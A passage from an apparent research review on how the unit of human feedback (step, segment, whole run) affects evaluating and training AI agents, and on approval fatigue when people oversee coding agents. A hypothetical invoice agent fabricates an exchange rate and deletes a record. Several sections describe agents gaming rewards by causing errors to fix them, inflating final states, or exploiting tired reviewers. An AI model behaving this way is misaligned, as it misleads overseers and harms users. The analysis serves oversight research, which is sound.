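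To save effort, Krishna and colleagues tested having each person rate only a random half of the clauses. The summaries ranked in nearly the same order as they did under full ratings (Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between judges rose by 30 to 40 percent. When judges of biomedical summaries rated 30 percent of the clauses or fewer, their scores varied more than ratings of the summary as a whole.

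Rating a sample works well here because the summaries contained many errors. Krishna and colleagues warn that it may fail for summaries with very few errors. In the invoice run, a reviewer who read a random 20 of the 40 steps would have a 50% chance of missing step 7, where the agent made up the exchange rate. Sampling steps is a reasonable way to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but it doesn't work well for deciding whether to trust a particular report.

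The choice of judges mattered at least as much as the choice of unit. On a screening test with altered clauses, freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 percent of the time and agreed well (a kappa of 0.71). Crowd workers with good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were right 62 percent of the time, not far above guessing, and agreed much less (a kappa of 0.15). The freelancers cost 15 to 20 dollars an hour.

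Averaging judgments across clauses treats every clause as equally important, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only faithfulness, which a judge can check one claim at a time. Judging each clause separately would not show whether a summary is coherent or leaves out the main point, because both depend on how its parts fit together.

### Replies and whole conversations

A chatbot's replies may look fine one at a time even when it repeats itself or contradicts something it said earlier. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of having crowd workers judge chatbots. Each conversation had six messages from the person and six from the bot.

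Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, to three related bots: one without training on dialogue, one that could give shorter replies, and one that was much smaller. In one method, workers saw replies from two bots at every turn and picked the better reply. In another, they read two complete conversations and picked the better bot. Other workers talked to one bot at a time, marked each reply as good or not, and rated the bot from 1 to 5 at the end. The table shows how often BlenderBot3B beat each of the other bots on the question of which one people would prefer to talk to.

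| Compared with | Two replies at each turn | Two whole conversations | One bot, reply by reply | One bot, rated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| Bot with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller bot | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

Smith and colleagues found that no method was best in every comparison. Workers who chose between replies very strongly preferred the bot with dialogue training, probably because a reply that makes no sense is obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. Differences in length were clearest when people could see both bots' output together. The smaller bot did about as well as the larger one when people chose between replies, but slightly worse when they judged whole conversations.

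The 93 percent figure is partly due to how Smith and colleagues counted. BlenderBot3B won 80 percent of the individual choices, or 82 percent when they left out the opening replies, which were mostly greetings. The figure rose to 93 percent when they counted only which bot had won more turns in each conversation. A developer who collects step-level verdicts must also choose how to combine them, and that choice can change the result as much as the choice of unit does.

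Choosing a reply at each turn also changes the conversation. The worker's pick becomes part of the history for both bots, so neither has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. This allows a fair comparison of single replies but may hide the repetition and contradiction that build up when one bot writes all of its side of the conversation. Similarly, when a supervisor corrects every bad step an agent takes, the run no longer shows where the agent would have ended up by itself.

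Comparing replies took 5.7 hours of workers' time for each pair of bots and each question, and comparing conversations took 6.0 hours. Final ratings of single bots varied the most when the researchers repeated the analysis on separate batches of data. These ratings also depended more on later replies than on earlier ones, in line with the ending effects in the previous section.

These chatbots are now far out of date, and the study had no correct answers to compare with. Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be better, so they considered a method more sensitive if it gave that bot a bigger lead. That expectation may be wrong for the comparison with the smaller bot, since earlier comparisons had found no significant difference between the two. The results show that the unit affects the size of a preference, but not which unit measures it correctly.

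### Which earlier step mattered?

Many AI systems now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people read it to understand how the system reached its conclusion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well readers can tell which earlier step a later step depended on. Unlike most of the studies above, it had known correct answers to compare with the readers' judgments.

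The researchers made the answer key by experimenting on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 as the models solved grade-school math problems. They took one sentence of a model's reasoning as the target, deleted a single earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. They fixed the settings so that the model would have produced the same words if nothing had been deleted. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the target. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a target and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. As a hint, people also saw the start of what the model wrote without the influential sentence.

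On average, people chose the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant reached 48 percent. A background in science or technology did not help, and neither did spending longer on a question.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants picked the same sentence, which would almost never happen by chance, but that sentence was correct on only 10 of the 25. Taking a majority vote among more labelers removes random mistakes, but most of the error here came from a reading of the text that many people shared. The size of the problem depends on the model. Participants scored 38 percent with DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent, which is below chance, with Qwen-3.

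One example shows why the task is hard. In a problem about James, who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 meters. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model began to plan its calculation instead of repeating the facts.

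The example also suggests a limit of the answer key. It records what made the model write a sentence next, which can differ from what justifies the sentence. The original problem also gave the length of the sprints, so the model could still state it after the restatement was deleted. If two earlier steps contain the same fact, deleting either one may likewise change nothing, even though the later step needs one of them. Some participants may have picked the sentence that logically supported the target, but they had clear instructions to predict the effect of a deletion and could not.

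The reliability of human labels on steps depends largely on the question reviewers are asked. Levy and colleagues did not ask whether any step was correct, so their results are not evidence that people cannot judge correctness. A reviewer of the invoice run can see at step 7 that the agent had no source for its exchange rate. The claim that step 7 caused the bad match at step 31 is a causal one, and several reviewers who agree on it could all be mistaken, though they can check it by recalculating with the true rate. Levy and colleagues also tested only single sentences of reasoning about simple math. An agent's actions leave traces in files and records, which may make their effects easier to follow than the influence of one sentence on another.

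### Steps in an agent's run

For the Counsel dataset from Pisupati and colleagues, three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, checked errors that language models had flagged in 225 agent runs of customer service and data analysis. They gave every flag one of three labels: the model was right about the step and the reason, was right about the step but explained the error badly, or should not have flagged the step.

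Of 1,131 flags, the experts accepted 49 percent in full, accepted only the location for 26 percent, and rejected 25 percent. The proportions depended heavily on the model. False alarms made up 13 percent of one model's flags and 41 percent of the flags from another model, which used little reasoning. The instructions defined errors broadly and included unnecessary and inefficient steps. In the invoice run, the models could therefore have flagged the deletion at step 15 even though the agent later restored the record.

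The agreement of 0.78 comes from 15 runs that all three experts labeled after practicing on sample runs and discussing their differences. A single expert labeled each of the other runs, and a senior annotator reviewed some of the decisions. At the experts' pace of 20 to 30 minutes a run, going through the collection once would take about 80 hours.

The experts had an easier task than annotators who must find errors themselves. A persuasive explanation from the model might also sway all three experts in the same direction, in which case part of their agreement would come from the model whose work they were checking. An experiment could test this by including incorrect flags with equally persuasive explanations.

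Counsel also does not show how much context changes the verdict on a step, although the experts saw the whole run and the models did not. In one case, a model objected to an intermediate step in a coding task, and the expert rejected the objection as premature because the step was reasonable. Later steps may have helped the experts see this, but the experts may also be better judges than the models. To separate the two explanations, the same experts would have to judge the same steps with and without the rest of the run, as Läubli and colleagues' translators judged sentences and articles.

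The experts labeled only the steps that at least one model had flagged, and skipped runs with no flags. Their labels therefore measure how often a reported error is real, but not how many errors went unreported. If every model had missed the invented exchange rate at step 7, no expert would have labeled that step, and the agreement figure would have been just as high.

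## What can an AI system learn from feedback at each level?

An AI system may learn very little from verdicts even when every reviewer agrees on them. The training algorithm has to infer from each verdict which actions the system should repeat, and one verdict may cover a single action or several hundred. The algorithm also depends on an assumption about what the reviewer meant. Praise for a step could mean that the step was correct, or only that it brought the agent closer to its goal. Different assumptions lead to different behavior, even when the labels are the same.

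### A run as an equation

Suppose a run has *H* steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and earns a *reward*, a number for how good that action was in the agent's situation. The agent never sees these rewards. It receives feedback only at the end of each of *m* equal segments, so each piece of feedback covers *H*/*m* steps. When *m* is 1, feedback comes once per run, and when *m* equals *H*, it comes after every step. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, used this model to study how much an agent gains from feedback at levels between these two extremes.

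The invoice run has 40 steps. If the agent learns only that their rewards add up to 12, it has one equation with 40 unknowns:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₄₀ = 12

Infinitely many combinations of rewards fit this equation, including some that give the careful steps low rewards and the invented exchange rate a high one. This is the credit assignment problem. Dividing the run into five equal segments gives five equations with eight unknowns each, which narrows the possibilities but does not determine each step's reward. Within one run, only feedback on all 40 steps would do that.

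More runs also help, because the agent's actions vary between runs. If the agent looks up the exchange rate in one run, assumes it in another, and otherwise does the same thing in both, the difference between their totals is the value of looking it up. Most runs differ in many places at once, so the algorithm has to solve for all the rewards together. In the same way, a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough grocery bills that list only quantities and totals.

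### A thumbs up or a total

Du and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. With *sum* feedback, the agent receives the total reward for each segment, plus random noise from every step. With *binary* feedback, it receives only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each segment. If a segment's total reward is *x*, the probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so a total of 0 gives a 50 percent chance and a total of 2 gives 88 percent.

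They measured how much less reward an agent earns over many runs, while it is still learning, than an agent that behaves as well as possible from the start. Under binary feedback, their upper bound on this shortfall contains the factor exp(*HR*/2*m*), where *R* is the largest reward a single step can earn. They also proved that in the hardest cases no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. The table shows the value of exp(*HR*/2*m*) for *H* = 100 and *R* = 0.5, which they used in simulations.

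| Segments per run (*m*) | Steps per segment | exp(*HR*/2*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 148 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 |

These figures show that most of the benefit comes well before the agent gets feedback on every step. They do not predict training times, because they describe worst cases and the bounds contain other terms.

The factor is so large for long segments because the thumbs-up curve flattens out. Suppose that a good agent earns a total of 10 in each run and a slightly worse one earns 9. By the formula, the good agent gets a thumbs down about once in 22,000 runs and the worse one about once in 8,100, so nearly every verdict on either agent is a thumbs up. If a developer instead divides each run into ten segments, worth 1 each for the good agent and 0.9 each for the other, the agents get a thumbs up for 73 and 71 percent of their segments. The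 developer could detect this difference equally reliably with about 1/280 as many runs. Because each run now needs ten verdicts, that means about 1/28 as many verdicts.

With sum feedback, by contrast, Du and colleagues proved that the best achievable loss does not depend on the number of segments, apart from logarithmic terms. Totals have no flat region, since 10 and 9 differ by as much as 1 and 0. And because the noise comes from the individual steps, the totals of five segments add up to exactly what the agent would have received for the whole run, noise included. With smaller segments, the agent learns more about where it earned its reward, but each segment gives it less information about the whole run, which is what counts. These two effects roughly cancel out.

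Simulations matched both results. As the number of segments rose from 1 to 100, the loss fell steeply under binary feedback but hardly changed under sum feedback. A program generated all the verdicts from the formulas, so the simulations involved no human judgment.

Human reviewers can give a thumbs up but can't report the sum of 40 hidden rewards, so the binary result seems more relevant to oversight. But that result assumes that a reviewer's approval depends on a segment's *total* reward, and people's overall ratings of pain and mood tend to follow the average instead. If reviewers approve of a run because its average quality is high, a longer run will not by itself move their verdicts onto the flat part of the curve. Segments could still help, but perhaps by much less than the exponential factor.

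### When one bad step decides the verdict

A safety reviewer may reject a whole segment because of a single dangerous action. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, by Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), the evaluator sees a complete run, then labels each segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Under this rule, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe.

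That product quickly approaches zero as segments get longer, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave every step the label of its segment and trained a classifier on the steps. This labels every unsafe step correctly but mislabels any safe step that shares a segment with an unsafe one. The classifier then treats a step as unsafe if it has appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

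In the invoice run, suppose the agent always adds up its totals correctly but usually does so just after accepting a bad match. If one segment covers both actions, the classifier will learn to treat adding up totals as something to avoid. More varied runs or shorter segments make this mistake less likely, but only labeling single steps is certain to prevent it. If the labels cover every situation, such mistakes can only make the learned safety limit too strict, so an agent that meets it also meets the true limit.

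The experiments also showed that a segment can be too long for the algorithm to learn anything from its label. In a driving simulator, the untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the algorithm no safe segments for comparison. Chirra and colleagues labeled single steps there, and also in tasks where a robot touched small obstacles only briefly. In the other tasks, one label per run was enough. An automated script with access to the true safety rule supplied all the labels, and the researchers note that people would make more errors.

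### Comparing short clips

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or reported being unable to compare them. A reward model learned from these judgments while the agent practiced, and the agent was trained to maximize the rewards the model predicted.

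The reward model gives each step a number and adds up the numbers in each clip. The larger the difference between the two totals, the more likely a person should be to prefer the clip with the higher one:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(total of A) / (e^(total of A) + e^(total of B))

If the step rewards total 3 for A and 2 for B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73 percent. During training, the algorithm adjusts the step rewards until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible. The agent therefore receives a reward for each step even though people never judge individual steps.

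Comparisons alone cannot determine those step rewards. If two steps always occur together in a clip, the algorithm can move reward from one to the other without changing any prediction. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out this limit and gets more information from people by having them select reasons when they choose between two clips of an agent moving around obstacles. The reward model must learn to predict both the choice and the reasons.

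Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length by timing the raters. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true, so that raters spent little time understanding the situation and still made many comparisons per hour. Longer clips were more useful per clip for training the reward model, but less useful per frame.

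"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that learning in the robot tasks became much worse when single frames replaced clips. The researchers estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the original results with single frames. A program supplied the labels for that test, so the advantage of clips did not come only from people finding them easier to understand. In the main experiments, contractors made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds for each, and one of the researchers labeled two of the robot tasks. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons that they made in less than an hour.

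An invoice agent's steps are harder to judge from a short excerpt than a robot's movements. Even in the experiments, the agent that learned from people's labels failed to get past the first level of the Atari game Q\*bert. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of the game were confusing. A reviewer comparing two five-step excerpts from invoice runs would probably have a similar problem.

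### What a preference expresses

The formula above assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in each clip. They measure this with *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behavior from the same starting point.

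A hypothetical robot starts five steps from a goal and loses one point for each step it takes until it reaches the goal. In clip A it takes two steps toward the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| | Clip A: toward the goal | Clip B: away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | −3 | −7 |
| Best possible reward from the start | −5 | −5 |
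| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The clips have the same summed reward, so people judging by that measure should choose each of them half the time. But clip A has lower regret, and the formula based on regret predicts that 98 percent of people will choose it. An algorithm based on summed reward could fit such choices only by giving the steps toward the goal a higher reward, although every step has the same reward.

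The two models can also favor opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding toward a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Summed reward favors the first car because the scrape lowers the second car's score and the coming crash is outside the clip, whereas regret favors the second car. In the invoice run, the agent's assumed exchange rate does no visible damage during the "gather" segment, so a reviewer who judged only what had happened so far might approve of the segment, while one who considered how the assumption would affect later steps would not.

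Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simple grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and agents trained with it behaved more as people wanted. The researchers also proved that, with unlimited data, regret-based preferences are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the right behavior. Preferences based on summed reward don't guarantee this in several situations, including when each segment is only one step long.

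But regret requires the reviewer to recognize the best possible behavior, which is harder in an unfamiliar field, and to judge the decision rather than its result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either one, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Lewis and Simmons found that people rate a decision more highly when a success follows it, so reviewers who know the result may not judge the decision alone.

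*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a model that requires less knowledge from the judge. The judge adds the reward in the segment to a guess about how well the *current* agent will do afterwards, so they need to know how this agent tends to behave but not what the ideal agent would do. Under this model, the judge also prefers a robot that approaches the goal to one that walks away.

In the model, segments can be too short as well as too long because the judge's guess can be wrong. The possible error has two parts. The first is proportional to √(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the number of steps in a segment and *N* is the number of steps the judge reads in each round of training. It grows with *L* because longer segments mean fewer judgments for the same amount of reading. The second is γ^(*L*−1) times the largest error in the judge's guess, where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later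 rewards less weight. With γ = 0.95, lengthening segments from 10 steps to 20 increases the first part by 41 percent and reduces the second by 40 percent. The best length therefore depends on how much the judge can read and how well they can foresee what the agent will do.

In simulations with a running robot, Assmus and colleagues found that the best segment length rose as they allowed the judge to read more. They also trained an older language model, GPT-J, to write less offensive text, using comparisons of either single sentences or whole passages. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), training on sentences became faster and training on whole passages became slower.

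An automatic classifier judged the text, and a program judged the robots. For segments, the program used the reward that the robot went on to earn, which a person watching a segment would have to guess. The theory also assumes that the effort of judging is proportional to the number of steps. But Christiano and colleagues' raters, like the people who checked summaries clause by clause, needed extra time at the start to understand the context, which is a reason to use longer segments than the formula suggests.

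### Why praise doesn't add up

When a person scores every step, training the agent to maximize the sum of the scores fails if the person uses praise to say "that was right" rather than as a reward for the agent to accumulate.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. In each trial, a different dog took a single step, and the trainer responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). The researchers added up each person's responses for a six-step loop in which a dog follows the path, then cuts back through the garden to its starting point. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of +1.20 per lap. A dog that maximized its reward would repeat this loop forever and never enter the house.

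People produced these loops by praising sensible steps. A dog that gets four praises worth 0.5 each and two scoldings worth −0.5 each has gained one point and can start again. Seventeen of the 39 people even rewarded the dog for being on the path when it was walking away from the house. Their dogs could have collected rewards just by pacing back and forth.

Most trainers did not correct this even when they worked with the same dog for longer. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. They gradually gave less praise as it improved, but 24 of them still gave it a positive total when it walked the loop on the last day.

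In these experiments the dogs followed a script, so the trainers never saw their praise backfire. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that learned from the feedback. Some dogs treated it as a reward to maximize, while others treated it as evidence about which actions the trainer considered correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to enter the house, while the first kept collecting praise along the path. Those dogs could learn the task, since simulated trainers who used rewards as incentives taught it to every kind of dog.

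An agent trained on human feedback may walk in circles to keep collecting praise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of "positive circuits" and trace it to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback. It arises when an agent gives future rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. An agent that considers only the immediate response has no reason to walk in circles, since it does whatever people praise most in each situation. But it cannot plan ahead, so the trainer has to know the right action at every step.

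Agents that work with files could find similar loops. Suppose a reviewer gives −0.5 when the invoice agent deletes a valid record and +1 when it notices and restores the record. The two steps total +0.5, which is more than the agent gets for leaving the record alone, so an agent that maximizes the sum would learn to make mistakes to fix them. Each score is reasonable as a comment on its step, and the problem comes entirely from adding the scores up.

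### Marking progress at freely chosen moments

One way to avoid such loops is to treat feedback as information about how the situation has changed. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) did this with agents that followed spoken-style instructions in a simulated house, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub. Raters watched recordings and marked any moment when the agent made clear progress toward the goal or moved away from it. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 recordings of about five minutes each, or about 14 per recording.

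The team considered comparing whole recordings, but each had its own rooms, instructions and conversation, so it was hard to say which was better. With marks, the comparison is between two moments of the *same* recording. If a rater marks progress when the agent picks up the tissue roll, the algorithm infers that the situation just after the mark is better than the one just before it. A reward model learns to give each moment a value *U* that fits these comparisons. Training skips pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them, because raters haven't said whether the situation improved overall.

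The reward for each step is then the *change* in value:

reward at step *t* = *U*(*t* + 1) − *U*(*t*)

Suppose picking up the roll raises the value from 0 to 2 and dropping it lowers the value back to 0. An agent that picks up the roll, drops it and picks it up again earns 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, the same as picking it up once. Over a whole run, the changes add up to the final value minus the initial one, so undoing and redoing progress earns nothing extra.

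This protection depends on the reward model giving the same value to the same situation. The team's model calculated the value from everything that had happened so far, so it could in principle rate the second pickup higher than the first. An agent could also learn to make the final situation look better than it is.

Agents trained this way did better than agents that had only imitated people. When people gave them live instructions, the agents succeeded a little over 90 percent as often as human players. The training roughly doubled their success rate on an automatic test of placing one object next to another. Human raters supplied all the marks, usually one rater per recording, though the team also created artificial failures by swapping instructions between recordings.

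Raters who choose their own moments don't have to judge every uneventful step, and the method doesn't require fixed-length segments. The examples of marked moments, such as picking up an object or putting it in place, resemble the event boundaries that people mark in films. However, raters can only mark what they notice. In a recording of the invoice run, the invented exchange rate would look like any other step, and a rater who missed it would leave it unmarked, just like a rater who had checked it and found nothing wrong.

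### Correct answers and correct steps

Math problems allow a direct comparison between judging results and judging steps, because a program can check the final answer while a person checks the reasoning. Researchers call training on these judgments *outcome supervision* and *process supervision*, respectively.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback by training language models on grade-school math problems. The models reached similar error rates on final answers, and outcome-based feedback needed fewer labels. But getting the reasoning right as well required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with correct final answers, the best combination of methods reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4 percent, from a previous best of 14.0 percent.

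*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder problems and found a clearer advantage for process supervision. People labeled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model, and a process reward model learned from their labels. Choosing among many attempts at each problem, this model picked a correct solution for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for a reward model that learned only from automatic checks of final answers. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the kind of label may not explain the whole difference.

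Lightman and colleagues scored a complete solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. One bad step can therefore ruin the whole solution, as in Chirra and colleagues' safety rule. Multiplying also prevents an agent from raising its score by adding correct but useless steps, which it could do if the step scores were summed.

The theory from Du and colleagues helps explain why outcome supervision can do so well. An agent whose feedback is a total can learn to increase it without knowing how much each step contributed. But they measure success by the same reward that produces the feedback. If a fault never affects the score, the agent has no reason to avoid it, however many runs it completes. The skipped check for double billing doesn't affect the score in any month without a duplicate, but a person judging the process could object to it every time.

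Labeling every step takes people a long time, so some methods estimate the value of intermediate work from results. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's reasoning into segments and estimates how much each one helped. In outline, the model attempts the rest of the problem many times from the start of a segment and many times from its end. If 30 percent of the attempts from the start succeed and 60 percent of those from the end do, the segment gets credit for the 30-point improvement. The credit is again a change in value, but it is estimated from the model's own attempts, and no person judges any segment.

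Guo and colleagues chose segments as a compromise between two other methods. One common method gives every part of an answer the same credit, based on the final result. Another estimates a separate value for each token, which requires an extra network that is hard to train accurately. Estimating values only at the ends of segments takes far fewer calculations, so the model can make enough attempts for each estimate to be reliable. On a set of grade-school problems, accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points higher than with either of the other methods. On harder problems, it was 7 to 11 points higher than with a single score for the whole answer.

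Segment-level *reward models* offer another compromise by scoring each phrase or other short stretch of text that is complete in meaning, instead of every token or the whole answer. Developers can train them on comparisons in which people chose between two complete answers, so the model infers the segment scores from judgments of whole answers. A dashboard showing these scores beside the segments of a run could easily give the impression that someone had reviewed each one.

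Estimating credit from repeated attempts is also harder for agents than for math. A developer can restart a language model from the middle of a calculation any number of times. To do the same with the invoice run, the developer would have to restore the files and records to their exact state at each boundary, and would need a simulated bank if the agent could make payments. The estimates would also depend on a reliable check of the final result. If that check accepted a report based on the invented exchange rate, the segment in which the agent invented the rate could receive as much credit as one in which it looked up the real rate.

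## How well do people catch an AI agent's errors when they approve steps or review finished runs?

In many of the training experiments, a program supplied the verdicts, but people who supervise working agents have to find mistakes unaided. They may approve each action before it happens, approve a plan before the work begins, or review the result afterwards. Evidence on approval comes mostly from usage data and one large test with dangerous commands, while evidence on reviewing finished work comes from small controlled trials.

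### Approving one action at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code generally required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm, or by turning the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

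Claude Code users approve nearly all of the agent's permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such requests, cites an approval rate of 93 percent. Anthropic reported a later figure of 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), to explain why it was changing the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated classifier, rather than the user, screens the agent's actions.

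A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are for harmful actions. Someone who reads every request and makes no mistakes blocks those 10 and approves 99 percent of all requests, while someone who approves everything without reading blocks none and approves 100 percent. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

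A researcher can tell the two people apart only by knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic ran a test in which the dangerous commands were known, and the website Hyrax reports the results. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked roughly 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), and its success rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

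The drop within sessions is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. The drop may also occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so that testers who were careless from the start make up a larger share of the late figures. Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the result depends on how well the test disguised its dangerous commands.

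Even an attentive person may not have enough information to know when to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a Python script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorizes all the code in the script.

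That last problem limits what step-level approval can achieve, because a single step in the log can have effects as large as those of a whole segment. If the invoice agent had put its whole matching procedure into one script, the approver would have seen one harmless-looking step that hid the deletion of a valid record.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, only 47.7 percent of participants believed that they read permission requests carefully. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Participants might accept a permission in one task or environment and refuse the same permission in another, so a fixed list of steps that need approval would not match what they wanted to be asked about.

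### Approving plans and finished changes

According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Hyrax infers from this gap that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex.

That may be true, but the same gap could arise because a plan covers more actions than a prompt does. Suppose a user objects to 3 percent of actions, and a plan covers 16 actions. If the objections are independent, the chance that the user objects to at least one action in the plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39 percent. A user who reviewed both with equal care would then reject plans and prompts at the reported rates. Users also have reasons other than errors to reject a plan. They may have changed their minds about the task, and it is easiest to change before the work begins.

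A person who approves a plan cannot catch a mistake that the agent has yet to make. The plan for the invoice run would have included a sensible step, converting euro amounts to dollars, but the agent discovered only at step 6 that it had no exchange rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust, which means accepting an AI system's correct results and rejecting its wrong ones.

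Habituation also seems to affect people who review larger units of work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests, which are finished sets of code changes that a reviewer can accept or send back. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of another agent, Devin. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least 5 points, 65 percent became more approving.

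*Habituation at the Gate* argues that rising approval is more likely due to habituation than to better agents, because reviewers also put less effort into their comments. This argument is not conclusive, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. A count of the defects that reviewers let through would be stronger evidence. Still, the pattern gives little reason to hope that people will stay alert if they judge fewer and larger pieces.

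### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. This is a stronger claim than that people get tired.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to supervise an agent as it works, because developers cannot test every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and people who check only the output miss many errors. The supervisor has to stay attentive, keep track of what the agent is doing, and understand the task. But the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, and the stream of prompts encourages quick, automatic responses. Because the agent does the work, its supervisor also gets less practice at the task. Mitchell and colleagues take this last point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony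 of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

They add that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, a tired supervisor's approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even harder.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no trial of its own. It relies on decades of automation research, other people's studies of AI users, and developers' accounts of how tedious it is to supervise an agent. Anthropic's test fits the claim that attention falls during repeated approval. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different activity from checking an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues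 call the feedback loop a potential one.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but people might still learn to do it. Anthropic's usage data from early 2026 contain a small sign of learning, since experienced users let more actions through but interrupted the agent more often.

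Two of the many remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose bear on the unit of judgment. In *batch review*, the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all of its changes together, so the reviewer can evaluate related actions side by side. This is segment-level judgment, and in the invoice run it would keep the reviewer from objecting to the deletion that the agent later reversed. The other remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's work from time to time and see whether the overseer still catches them, which would measure attention in a way that approval rates cannot. Mitchell and colleagues base both proposals on earlier research and have not tested whether they help people who oversee agents.

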